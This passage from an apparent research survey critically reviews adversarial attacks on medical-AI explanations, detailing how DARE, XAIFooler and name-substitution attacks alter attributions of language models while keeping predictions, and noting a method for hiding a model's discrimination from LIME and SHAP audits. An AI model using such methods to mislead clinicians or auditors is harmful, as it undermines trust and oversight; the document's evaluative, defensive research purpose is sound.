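None of these studies attacked the explanations of a medical foundation model, a large network pretrained on many medical images and then adapted to particular tasks. The closest evidence is Babadi and Karimipour's attack on CLIP, which used everyday photographs. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) includes CLIP in a comparison of attribution methods on ten MedMNIST datasets, among them the skin and retinal images that Repetto and colleagues used. It leaves out the children's chest radiographs because evaluation scores on them varied too much, which is a reason to treat the MedMNIST chest results with more caution than the others.

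## Attacks on explanations of biomedical text

An attacker who alters text has to swap whole words, because there is no slightly different version of the word "fever". The classifier represents words as continuous embeddings, and the gradient gives the direction in which moving an embedding changes the attribution map fastest, but almost no point in that direction corresponds to a real word. The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of real words. With five possible replacements per word, a 128-word drug review has about 85 trillion versions that differ from the original in exactly six places.

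Limiting the size of a change guarantees less for text than for images. A radiograph looks the same if any of its pixels change by up to two grey levels, but replacing one word can turn "no evidence of malignancy" into "clear evidence of malignancy". If the attribution map also changes, this should not count as fragility, because the report now means something different. An attack on a text explanation must therefore preserve the meaning as well as the prediction, which requires some way to measure meaning.

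*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) describes word substitutions that change the attribution maps of general text classifiers while confidence in the correct class stays stable. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) extended the approach to medical text. They worried most about unfaithful explanations that still look convincing to a doctor, so they looked for replacements that seem natural to a specialist.

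### How DARE chooses words

DARE is short for "domain-adaptive attribution robustness estimator". For each text $s$, it estimates a robustness constant, which is the largest ratio of map change to meaning change:

$$r(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in \mathcal{N}(s)} \frac{d\big(\Phi(\tilde{s}), \Phi(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{class}(\tilde{s}) = \text{class}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(s)$ is the set of altered texts that the attacker may use, $d$ is the distance between two attribution maps, and $d_s$ is the distance in meaning between two texts. Each word's score is the sum of the scores across its embedding. Despite the constant's name, a high value means the explanation is fragile.

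The program first ranks the words by how strongly each one affects the map, measured by the size of the gradient of the map distance with respect to the word's embedding. The distance between a map and itself is already at its minimum, where the gradient is uninformative, so the program slightly perturbs the embeddings before computing it. Other attacks rerun the classifier with each word masked in turn, which would be slow for a 2,500-word discharge summary.

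The program then works down the list, skipping very common words such as "the". For each remaining word, a masked language model generates possible replacements. The model is trained to fill in blanks, so the replacements fit the surrounding sentence. The program tries each one in the text and discards any that changes the prediction. If a text has several labels, the whole set of predicted labels must stay the same, and the program adds together the attribution maps for those labels.

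The program keeps the passing candidate that most increases $r$, the map change per unit of meaning change. It leaves the new word in the text and moves on to the next one, until it has replaced the maximum allowed share of words. This greedy search never revisits earlier choices, so it can miss a better combination, and the constant it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

That selection rule comes from the paper's text, but the printed algorithm keeps whichever candidate changes the map most, regardless of the distance in meaning. Suppose one candidate moves the map by 0.30 and leaves the texts 0.99 similar, while another moves it by 0.45 and leaves them 0.85 similar. The ratio of map change to distance in meaning is 30 for the first and 3 for the second, so the rule in the text would select the first and the printed algorithm the second. Some of the published replacements change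 the meaning so much that the researchers seem more likely to have run the printed algorithm.

### Reviews, abstracts and discharge summaries

Ivankay and colleagues tested drug reviews, cancer abstracts and discharge summaries. Patients wrote the reviews in everyday language and rated each drug from 1 to 10, and the researchers merged these ratings into five classes. The abstracts come from the Hallmarks of Cancer dataset, whose labels are biological traits of tumours, such as invading other tissue. The discharge summaries come from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, and their labels are ICD-9 codes for diagnoses and procedures.

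| | Drug reviews | Cancer abstracts | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 215,063 | 1,852 | 59,647 |
| Labels | 5 rating classes | 10 hallmarks | 50 most frequent codes |
| Classifier | RoBERTa | BioLinkBERT | Clinical-Longformer |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128 | 256 | 4,096 |
| F1 score of the ordinary model | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Source of replacements | DistilRoBERTa | PubMedBERT | Clinical-Longformer |
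| Candidates per word | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest share of words replaced | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The F1 score combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The limits allow about six replacements in a full-length review and about twelve in an abstract or an average discharge summary.

To choose the masked language models, the researchers hid each word of each text in turn and counted how often the original was among a model's top five predictions. For the cancer abstracts, this was 90.8% of words with PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers, and 73.3% with DistilBERT, a general model used in earlier attacks. The gap was wider on the discharge summaries, at 86.7% for Clinical-Longformer and 58.0% for DistilBERT. Clinical-Longformer had already been trained on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, which probably helped. A model that scores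 well can predict which words tend to occur in a given place, but the test doesn't measure whether its other predictions mean the same as the original word.

### How far the maps moved

The researchers attacked the simple gradient, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the classifiers' attention weights. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the maps before and after the attack, for classifiers with ordinary training. (Ivankay and colleagues also tried training methods that made the maps more stable.)

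| | Simple gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Cancer abstracts | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

For integrated gradients on discharge summaries, the attack reduced the average cosine similarity between the old and new scores to zero by changing at most one word in 200. At a similarity of zero, the old scores do not help predict the new ones. Individual texts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some maps kept much of their original pattern while others partly reversed.

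Attention weights look far more stable, at about 0.7 on every dataset, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated attention maps have a positive cosine similarity, which would be about 0.5 if the weights in both followed an exponential distribution. Scores from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can be positive or negative, so the similarity between unrelated maps averages near zero, and the similarity between reversed maps is negative. The simple gradient has the same advantage as attention if the researchers used absolute values, as its usual definition does.

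Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of three methods to attack on photographs, but here, on biomedical text, it was among the easiest. The difference may be due to the text, the classifiers or just the measure used.

Ivankay and colleagues also did not test random replacements from the same language models, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the search and how much would follow from swapping any dozen words. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) offers a partial answer from general text. For encoder models, the family that includes all three DARE classifiers, replacing words with synonyms or translating a text into another language and back flipped the explanation in only about 3% of cases. Deleting words flipped it in 83%. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to do little harm by itself, although counting flips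 is coarser than measuring cosine similarity and may miss smaller changes.

### The robustness constant

The robustness constant also takes account of how much the text changed. Ivankay and colleagues measured this with a similarity score from a RoBERTa model trained on MedSTS, a dataset of clinical sentences for judging similarity in meaning. A score of 1 means that the model considers two texts equivalent. For integrated gradients on the cancer abstracts, the average similarity was 0.79 between the texts and 0.06 between the maps. The constant is then

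$$r \approx \frac{(1 - 0.06)/2}{1 - 0.79} = \frac{0.47}{0.21} \approx 2.2$$

which matches the published value. The paper does not spell out this formula for the distance between maps. It is inferred from the figures, and it reproduces nine of the twelve constants for the ordinary classifiers to within rounding.

The close match is a little odd. The constant should be an average of the ratios for individual texts, but the calculation divides one average by another. The two results can differ greatly because some altered texts have a similarity of 1.0 to the original, which makes the denominators of their individual ratios almost zero. In one review of the antidepressant Brintellix, the text similarity was 1.0 and the map similarity was −0.18. Even if the text similarity was rounded up from 0.995, the ratio for this review would be 118, whereas the highest published constant for drug reviews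 is 4.1. The published values therefore look like ratios of averages, which are stable but don't show how fragile the worst cases are.

Dividing by the change in meaning also reverses the order of the datasets. Integrated gradients maps changed much less on drug reviews than on cancer abstracts (map similarity 0.48 vs. 0.06). But the constant was higher on the reviews (3.3 vs. 2.2) because the perturbed reviews stayed closer to the original texts. If the average text similarity for the reviews were 0.88 instead of 0.92, the two constants would be equal. An error of a few hundredths in the similarity score could therefore change which dataset counts as more fragile.

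The similarity scores may not reliably measure how well the attack preserved meaning in long documents. The attack could change up to 5% of the words in a review but only 0.5% in a discharge summary, yet the average similarity was lower for the summaries (0.82 to 0.88) than for the reviews (0.91 to 0.92). The lighter edits are unlikely to have altered the meaning more. A model trained on pairs of sentences may not give comparable scores for documents of 2,500 words, and a standard RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time.

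### Replacements that change the meaning

The published examples below allow a more direct check. They all come from attacks on classifiers with ordinary training. The attack on the Zoloft review replaced only one word, while the others made several changes, one of which is shown.

| Subject | Original wording | Altered wording | Text similarity | Map similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoloft review | "better or happier" | "better or anything" | 0.99 | −0.32 |
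| Lexapro review | "other ssri's have either: made me more anxious" | "My ssri's have never made me more anxious" | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| NuvaRing review | "i so far do really like this" | "lol so NOT do i like this" | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Gabapentin review | "mom is 98 years old" | "mom is 8 years old" | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Abstract on tumour invasion | "breast cancer cell invasion" | "breast cancer cell proliferation" | 0.72 | −0.20 |
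| Abstract on tumour metabolism | "the warburg effect" | "the pasteur effect" | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The Zoloft review is the paper's best evidence of fragility. The patient writes that they "didn't feel much better or happier", and the altered sentence expresses much the same disappointment. The classifier's confidence in the low rating stayed at 1.0, but the attribution map partly reversed, and words that had counted in favour of the rating now counted against it.

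In most of the other examples, the edits change the meaning of the text. The Lexapro patient originally complained that similar drugs had caused anxiety, weight gain and fatigue, but the altered review says they never did. The two metabolic effects are nearly opposites, since the Warburg effect is the tendency of tumour cells to make lactic acid even when oxygen is present, and the Pasteur effect is the suppression of fermentation by oxygen. Invasion and uncontrolled growth are separate hallmarks of cancer, so that replacement changes what the classifier has to detect.

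If the meaning has changed, a changed attribution map may be correct. A faithful explanation of the NuvaRing review should now give "NOT" a large score against a favourable rating. The prediction is suspicious because the classifier still assigned the review to the class for ratings of 7 or 8, with a confidence of 1.0, even though the patient now dislikes the product. The prediction-preserving condition assumes that the right answer stays the same, and here it probably didn't. The attack found an error in the classifier, which is worth knowing about but is not evidence of a fragile explanation.

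The similarity score does not reliably catch such changes. In a review of the diabetes drug Invokana, the attack changed a patient's "maximum dosage" of metformin to the "recommended dosage", and the similarity was 1.0. A doctor would read the two differently, since a patient on the maximum dosage cannot have it increased. In the Brintellix review, "another failed med" became "another miracle med", also with a similarity of 1.0. Both examples come from attacks on classifiers with robust training, but the score depends only on the two texts, so it would be the same for any classifier. The scores may be high because the texts share nearly all their words, which outweigh the few that differ.

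These changes are likely because the replacements come from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the blank, and opposites often fit as well as synonyms do. Almost any number fits in "mom is ___ years old". The printed algorithm does not filter for synonyms or require a minimum similarity, and Ivankay and colleagues did not ask clinicians or other readers to judge the altered texts.

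Perturbation plausibility is the degree to which an altered input still reads like a genuine case in its domain. Preserving the original meaning is a stricter requirement, because a believable discharge summary can describe a different patient. DARE's domain-specific language models mainly help with plausibility, and the results are uneven. An abstract about breast cancer cell proliferation reads naturally, but a text that mentions an eight-year-old mother does not.

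*GAPS* (2025), a clinical benchmark, sets a stricter standard. It tests AI clinicians on reworded questions that must keep the original medical entities, values, units and any conditions on when the question applies. It allows "advised" for "recommended", or "kidneys not great" for a reduced filtration rate. The change to the Zoloft review would meet this standard, but the new age, the new metabolic effect and the new dosage would not.

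*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) compares replacing terms with synonyms and replacing them with different concepts. Every model's F1 fell more with different concepts than with synonyms, and replacing 30% of terms with synonyms had only a slight effect. The study measured predictions, not attributions. Running DARE twice, once with synonyms only and once with any word that fits, would show how much of the reported change in the attribution maps remains when the meaning stays the same.

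Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge other limits. DARE gives no guaranteed bound on robustness, so an explanation that withstands it could still fail against a stronger attack. They examined only the robustness aspect of faithfulness and assumed, without testing, that the attribution methods reflect the classifier's behaviour to some extent. DARE also needs a masked language model for the domain and gradients down to the embedding layer, so an attacker who can only submit texts and read the answers cannot use it.

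### Drug and disease names in exam questions

An attack on medical exam questions needs much less access. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, replaced one drug or disease name in a wrong answer option with another name of the same type. They left the patient's history, the question and the correct option unchanged. They drew the replacements from lists of more than 2,300 approved drugs and 9,800 diseases, and the questions from two collections of American and Indian medical exam questions.

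The attack draws the new name at random but weights the draw by distance in meaning from the correct answer. If $h_j$ is the distance between the correct answer and name $j$, the probability of choosing that name is

$$p_j = \frac{h_j^{\,n}}{\sum_i h_i^{\,n}}$$

A negative $n$ favours names close to the correct answer, a positive $n$ favours distant ones, and $n = 0$ makes every name equally likely. Attacks using close names usually succeeded more often. The medical model JSL-MedLM3-8B answered 77% of the American disease questions correctly. Against it, a single random replacement succeeded 9.5% of the time, compared with 18.5% for a single draw weighted towards close names. Some of these successes are debatable. One of the researchers' examples offers "diabetes" as a wrong option when the correct answer is type 2 diabetes, and a doctor might hesitate to mark it wrong.

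Xian and colleagues computed Shapley values for every token before and after the attack to see how the explanations changed. One question was about which drugs to add for a 73-year-old man with chest pain on exertion. Flan-T5-large correctly chose option B, metoprolol and a statin. When the attack replaced metoprolol in option C with N-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar, the model switched to option D, amlodipine and a statin, although neither B nor D had changed. The Shapley values also shifted, especially near the replaced name.

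Xian and colleagues call the new explanation deceptive because it supports the wrong answer even though the patient's history has not changed. But the model's answer changed too, so the new explanation is not evidence of fragility. The danger is that a doctor might take a coherent explanation as a sign that the answer is correct.

The Shapley values may have explained little even before the attack. Xian and colleagues found that the token with the highest value closely tracked the model's choice, both before and after the attack. They link this to the way language models tie an answer to its option letter. If the top token is just the letter of the chosen option, the explanation mostly repeats the answer and gives no medical reason for it. Xian and colleagues illustrate the change in Shapley values with examples but give no average over the test questions, so the study does not establish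 how often the change occurs.

### Newer clinical language models

Recent research on clinical language models has focused more on unstable explanations than on deliberate attacks on them. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, studied a language model, ModernBERT, that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls with 72% accuracy. They suspected that attributions are unstable because a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

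The stability score compares the relative change in an explanation with the relative change in the input, so a lower score means a more stable explanation. The sparse autoencoder alone made almost no difference. For patients with Alzheimer's disease, one gradient-based method scored 5.61 without it and 5.63 with it. The score fell to 1.62 only when a second network combined six attribution methods into one explanation.

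This improvement is hard to interpret because the second network's training objective includes the stability score. An explanation that was the same for every patient would be perfectly stable but useless to a doctor. The study also did not search for damaging perturbations, so its scores do not measure how stable the combined explanation would be under an attack like DARE.

Explanations of larger models may be less fragile. In the general-text comparison that found few flips from synonyms, explanations flipped in about 15% of cases for text-generating models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and in 8% for one with 70 billion. Those figures average over several kinds of perturbation, including deleted and shuffled words. The largest classifier in the DARE tests had about 149 million parameters, so the DARE results may overstate the fragility of current systems, but confirming this would require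 attacking the larger models directly.

Extending DARE to LIME or SHAP would also require handling the random variation in their explanations. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses 1,000 altered copies of each text for both methods, well above the software's default, to keep that variation tolerable. An attacker would have to repeat the whole procedure for every candidate word, so testing five candidates for each of 100 words would take half a million runs of the classifier for one abstract.

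Annotated discharge summaries now offer a better way to judge the harm from these attacks. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) describes how researchers marked the passages that support each medical code in part of MIMIC-III. Studies of explainable coding have since used such evidence to assess faithfulness and plausibility. Unlike a cosine similarity of zero, the same annotations would show whether an attack moves importance away from the passages that justify a code or only shifts it among words that matter little.

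## LIME and SHAP on patient data

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so a jump in the classifier's slope doesn't affect them directly. Their scores for two nearly identical patients can still differ because the software samples altered inputs at random, the classifier may really behave differently a short distance away, and some of the altered inputs describe patients who could not exist.

### Random samples

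Kernel SHAP fills in missing features from a background sample of other patients, often 100 of them. For a linear classifier with standardised features, the score of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \bar b_i)$, where $\bar b_i$ is the feature's average in the background sample. With 100 patients, that average has a standard error of 0.1. A creatinine value half a standard deviation above the population average would score about $0.5\,w_i$, give or take $0.1\,w_i$, even in an unaltered record.

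In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP five times on the same trained model and input, each time with a new background sample of 100. In an example from a credit dataset, two runs shared none of their top three features. The explanations differed between runs even for predictions the model made with high confidence.

One of the four datasets was medical, with 392 people and eight features for predicting diabetes. Kernel SHAP can cover all 256 subsets of eight features, so differences between its runs on these data should come only from the choice of background patients.

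The researchers also retrained the models with new random seeds. On smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did, and on larger datasets it changed them less. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) also found that LIME and SHAP explanations of lung cancer risk depended on the proportion of cancer cases in the training data. Retraining produced a different model in both experiments, so these changes do not count as fragility.

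Using a smaller background dataset can make SHAP more repeatable without making it more accurate. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background data by a few cluster centres, repeated runs agreed more closely, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data.

### Steps in the classifier's output

TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision-tree models, computes Shapley values without sampling subsets. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* notes that TreeSHAP's scores are deterministic but can still be unstable, particularly when features are correlated.

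A tree model's output changes in steps, and so do its Shapley values. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to a patient's diabetes risk if fasting glucose exceeds 7.0 mmol/l, and another 0.3 if HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, exceeds 6.5%. A patient's first test gives 7.1 mmol/l and 6.4%, and a repeat test gives 6.9 mmol/l and 6.6%. The predicted risk is the same for both tests, but the Shapley values for glucose and HbA1c, relative to a patient below both thresholds, change from (0.3, 0) to (0, 0.3).

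In the earlier example with creatinine and cystatin C, the Shapley values barely changed because the score was continuous. Here, ordinary measurement error could switch the whole attribution from one test to the other. Both explanations are accurate, because the model relies on a different threshold each time.

### Patients who could not exist

Suppose creatinine and urea are rescaled so that the average patient has a value of zero for both, and no real patient's two values differ by more than 1. A classifier computes

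$$S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10 \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

where $x_1$ is creatinine and $x_2$ is urea. The second term is zero for every real patient, so nothing in the training data would expose it. A patient at (3, 3) has a score of 3. To compute the Shapley values with a baseline of zero, though, the software also needs the score at (3, 0), an impossible patient, and that score is 23. The Shapley values come out at 13 for creatinine and −10 for urea. Without the extra term they would be 3 and 0.

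The impossible patient also makes the explanation less stable. Raising both input values by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.1 but changes the two Shapley values by 0.6 and −0.5.

Two classifiers can therefore agree on every real patient and still receive very different explanations. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* bounds this difference. For classifiers that output probabilities, it implies that if a share $q$ of the filled-in inputs is unrealistic, the two classifiers' expected predictions from the same known features can differ by up to $q$. A developer could exploit this without altering patient records. As Sarpong and Commey describe, Slack and colleagues showed how to train a model that discriminates on real data while LIME and Kernel SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations.

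### Running the explanation again on the same patient

To measure the effect of random sampling, one can explain the unchanged record several times with different random seeds. Let $\hat\phi(x)$ be the scores from one run and $\phi(x)$ their average over many runs. If the runs are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi(\tilde x) - \hat\phi(x)\|^2 = \|\phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x)\|^2 + V(\tilde x) + V(x)$$

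where $\tilde x$ is the altered record and $V$ is the variance of the scores between runs, added up over all features. Two runs on the unchanged record differ by $2V(x)$ on average, in squared distance. If $V$ is about the same for both records, subtracting this figure from the squared distance between the original and altered records leaves an estimate of the real change. The subtraction works only for squared distance. With top-k overlap or a rank correlation, one has to report the two comparisons side by side.

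Using the same random seed for both records reduces the noise, but the result then depends on one particular sample. It's better to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

Any change that remains after this correction may come from a step in the model or from inputs that describe impossible patients. To tell these apart, an auditor could fill in missing values only from similar patients. If the change disappears, the unrealistic inputs probably caused it. This check is imperfect because it relies on conditional Shapley values, which are themselves unstable when features are strongly correlated.

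### An attack on LIME with a repeat-run baseline

As a control for the attack on LIME in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) first varied the number of altered copies that LIME samples, between 1,000 and 7,000, while leaving the input text unchanged. On patients' descriptions of their symptoms, the explanations were on average 84% similar to those from the default of 5,000 copies. On film reviews, which are about eight times as long, the similarity was 71.5%. An earlier attack by other researchers used only 500 copies, which Burger and colleagues say greatly overstated LIME's instability.

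The XAIFooler attack replaces words with near-synonyms that are the same part of speech. It leaves the most important words in place, so the explanation can't change merely because one of them is gone. It ranks the other words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, then tries replacements in that order. It keeps a replacement if the predicted class stays the same and the explanation moves further from the original, as measured by rank-biased overlap. It can change at most 10% of the words, or three words in a short text.

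In one example, a patient describes a rash that gets worse in winter and also mentions joint pain. The attack changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The word "joint" fell from third place to eleventh, and the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers. (That is a strange diagnosis for a rash with joint pain, so the explanation may not have been much use to begin with.)

The researchers tested the attack on three classifiers that choose among 21 diagnoses. The table shows how many of LIME's top three words stayed in the top three, on average.

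| Classifier | Same text, LIME run again | Random word replacements | XAIFooler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| BERT | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 76% | 77% | 67% |

LIME's sampling noise accounts for much of the apparent damage from the attack. On RoBERTa, the attack displaced 33% of the top words, but rerunning LIME on the same text displaced 24%. Beyond this noise, the attack added 9 percentage points on RoBERTa, 11 on BERT and 15 on DistilBERT.

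Even these figures may be too high. The attack runs LIME on many candidate texts and keeps those with the lowest similarity, so it tends to select texts that scored low by chance in LIME's random sampling, as well as those with damaging word changes. The repeat-run baseline has no such selection. Unless the attack reruns LIME on the final text with fresh samples, a fairer baseline would run LIME on the original text as many times as the attack did and keep the lowest similarity.

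### Small noise on four healthcare tables

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods on four public healthcare tabular datasets, used to predict caesarean sections (26,284 records), diabetic retinopathy (1,151), breast cancer (569) and early-stage diabetes (520). The researchers trained five models on each dataset and used LIME, TreeSHAP and Anchors to explain the random forest, which had the best average rank. Anchors produces an if-then rule instead of scores, and patients who meet the rule's conditions almost always get the same prediction.

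The comparison also included two models with built-in explanations. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a learned curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features. TabNet is a neural network that uses attention to select features for each patient.

To test stability, Qureshi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every value in the record, without retraining the model. For the scoring methods, they summed the absolute changes in all the scores. For Anchors, they took all the features in the rules produced before and after adding noise, and measured the share that appeared in only one rule. Both measures are zero when nothing changes, but their scales differ. The Anchors results below are for rules with a required precision of 90%.

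| Method | Caesarean section | Retinopathy | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the random forest | 0.0477 | 0.0428 | 0.0422 | 0.0672 |
| TreeSHAP on the random forest | 0.0002 | 0.0132 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |
| EBM | 0.0000 | 0.0021 | 0.0175 | 0.0000 |
| TabNet | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 | 0.0201 |
| Anchors on the random forest | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

LIME's explanations changed more than TreeSHAP's on every table. On the caesarean data they changed more than two hundred times as much, although both methods explained the same forest. The tiny change in TreeSHAP's explanations suggests that the noise hardly affected the forest's behaviour, so most of LIME's change probably came from LIME itself, most likely from its random sampling. The researchers fixed their seeds, but LIME would still draw new samples for the second explanation unless the program reset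 the seed in between. They report no repeat runs on unchanged records, which would show how much LIME's explanations vary without added noise.

Another possible cause is the way the software divides values into bins. The published rules for early diabetes contain conditions such as "Polyuria ≤ 0.00", where 0 means that the patient does not have the symptom. Noise can turn 0 into 0.004, which exceeds that limit. The forest would normally split such a column halfway between 0 and 1 and so ignore the change, but the explanation would treat the patient as having the symptom. LIME's software also bins values by default.

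The paper's example of an unstable Anchors rule is doubtful. The rule for the original record includes "Age ≤ 47.50", while the rule for what is supposedly the same patient after noise is added includes "Age > 58.00". A patient has to meet all the conditions in their own rule, and noise of this size cannot add ten years to someone's age, so the two rules probably belong to different patients.

An explanation with a low score can still be of little use. TabNet's explanations were almost perfectly stable on the breast cancer data, but its accuracy there was only 43%, compared with 97% for the random forest. The EBM is a better candidate, since its accuracy was at least 95% on three of the datasets and 69% on retinopathy, where every model performed poorly. But EBM scores and SHAP scores can be in different units, so a smaller sum of changes does not prove greater stability.

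Qureshi and colleagues caution that the noise is not a clinically realistic change in a patient. It is added without regard to categories or physiological ranges, and a change of 0.01 can be trivial in one column and large in another. The age limits in the published rules suggest that the researchers did not rescale the columns. In the standard breast cancer dataset with 569 records, tumour area runs from about 140 to 2,500, while average fractal dimension, which measures how irregular the outline is, runs from about 0.05 to 0.10. Noise of 0.01 would barely affect the area but would equal a fifth of the range of fractal dimension.

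### Proven limits

For some models, mathematics can rule out large changes in the explanation. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee prove that

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; G\; \|x - \tilde x\|_2$$

for Shapley values with $d$ features. The factor $G$ depends on the model and on how the software removes features. If it fills them in from a fixed baseline, or from other patients regardless of the known features, $G$ equals $L$, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change anywhere. If it draws them only from patients who match the known features, then

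$$G = L + 2BM$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of the model's output, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change with the known ones.

Correlation between features makes $M$ larger. For two standardised, normally distributed laboratory values, the paper's formula gives $M = 0$ if they are independent, about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 5.0 at 0.99. With $L = B = 1$, $G$ is then 1, 5.4 and 11. Filling in values from matching patients avoids impossible combinations but weakens the guarantee against small changes in the record.

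The proof assumes that $L$ is finite. This is true of most neural networks but not of a random forest, whose output jumps, so the limit doesn't cover the forest that Qureshi and colleagues explained. The proof also assumes exact averages over the filled-in values, although an appendix extends the analysis to sampling. LIME is harder to cover because its formula depends on the user's settings.

Lin and colleagues concede that the limits are often far too loose. For a linear classifier with 20 features, changing every value by 0.01 moves the SHAP scores by $0.01L$, while the theorem's limit is $0.4L$, or 40 times as much. The limit is loose partly because $L$ has to hold for every conceivable input, including those no real patient could produce.

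### Realistic changes to a patient's record

Whether a perturbation to tabular patient data is plausible depends on what each column represents. A repeat blood test can give a slightly different sodium value, so the perturbation budget for sodium should reflect the laboratory's measurement error. Age at admission, past operations and family history should stay fixed unless the test is about recording errors. Categories can only change to other valid categories, not to intermediate values such as a smoking status of 1.01. Calculated columns must stay consistent with their inputs, so if an attacker raises a patient's body mass index, weight or height must change to match.

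Physiological links between markers constrain real changes in a patient much more than they constrain measurement error. Creatinine and cystatin C usually rise together when kidney function declines, so a record in which one rises sharply while the other falls is unlikely to reflect the course of a disease. But errors in two separate laboratory tests can easily go in opposite directions. A small perturbation that moves the two values apart is therefore a fair test of an explanation's stability, even though the markers are correlated.

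Research on counterfactual explanations, which looks for changes to a record that would alter the prediction, already uses some of these rules. When studying how to prevent type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, Lenatti limited which features could change and required the changes to follow a causal structure. Tests of explanation stability could adopt the same rules but allow much smaller changes.

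### Constrained attacks on patient records

In 2026 Karikari attacked three clinical models under clinically plausible constraints: a random forest for diabetes and logistic regressions for heart disease and stroke. Karikari attacked the forest with HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predicted classes, and the logistic regressions with a search that altered the raw patient values step by step. The successful attacks exploited the inputs that could change most freely, not those most important to the model overall. In the diabetes model, the attack also changed which feature SHAP ranked first.

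These attacks were designed to change the prediction, so the new SHAP ranking does not show that the explanation is fragile. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so at least one score must change whenever the output does. In a logistic regression explained on the log-odds scale with a fixed background, each score changes by exactly the feature's weight times the change in the feature's value. The explanation then accurately describes why the altered record gets a different prediction. A clinician could still be misled because the altered values are false.

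Karikari tried to manipulate the explanation itself after the models had been defended, and found it very difficult. Karikari takes this as a sign that plausibility limits give an attacker fewer options. The defences may also have contributed, since training on adversarial examples had stopped every attack in the study. The other defence, clipping extreme values, worked only against attacks on the linear models that pushed values to their limits. It failed against the small, spread-out changes that fooled the forest.

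In *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, Razmi, Lou and colleagues attacked explanations while requiring the predicted class to stay the same. Their model takes vital signs and laboratory results over time as input. The attack searches for input changes that move a patient's explanation towards a target, such as the explanation for another, randomly chosen patient. Whenever the class changes, the search halves the weight on reaching the target and doubles the weight on keeping the class, until the original prediction returns.

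Razmi and colleagues kept the perturbation small by penalising the sum of all absolute changes instead of capping each value separately. This penalty tends to concentrate the changes in a few entries, which suits patient records because many values are zero or filled in by software. It does not by itself enforce physiological links between entries. An existing detector for tampered patient records failed to catch the attack. However, the explanations came from the model's own attention weights, and the search used gradients, so the result does not show how LIME or SHAP would respond to the same altered records.

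## Whether a fragile explanation is unfaithful

Many researchers treat fragility as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Ivankay and colleagues, for example, use the change in the attribution map under attack to characterise faithfulness. Inferring unfaithfulness from fragility depends on an assumption about how models reach their predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Because nobody had a standard way to compare reasoning processes, they looked for the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One of these, the prediction assumption, is that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar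 outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg were describing common practice, and they left the question of whether the assumption is true to later work.

Applied to an attack on an explanation, the argument runs as follows:

1. The original and altered inputs are nearly identical.
2. The model makes the same prediction for both.
3. The model therefore reasoned in the same way both times.
4. Faithful explanations of the same reasoning would be alike.
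5. The two explanations differ, so at least one of them is unfaithful.

Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't identify the unfaithful map. It could be the original one.

### Same class, different reasoning

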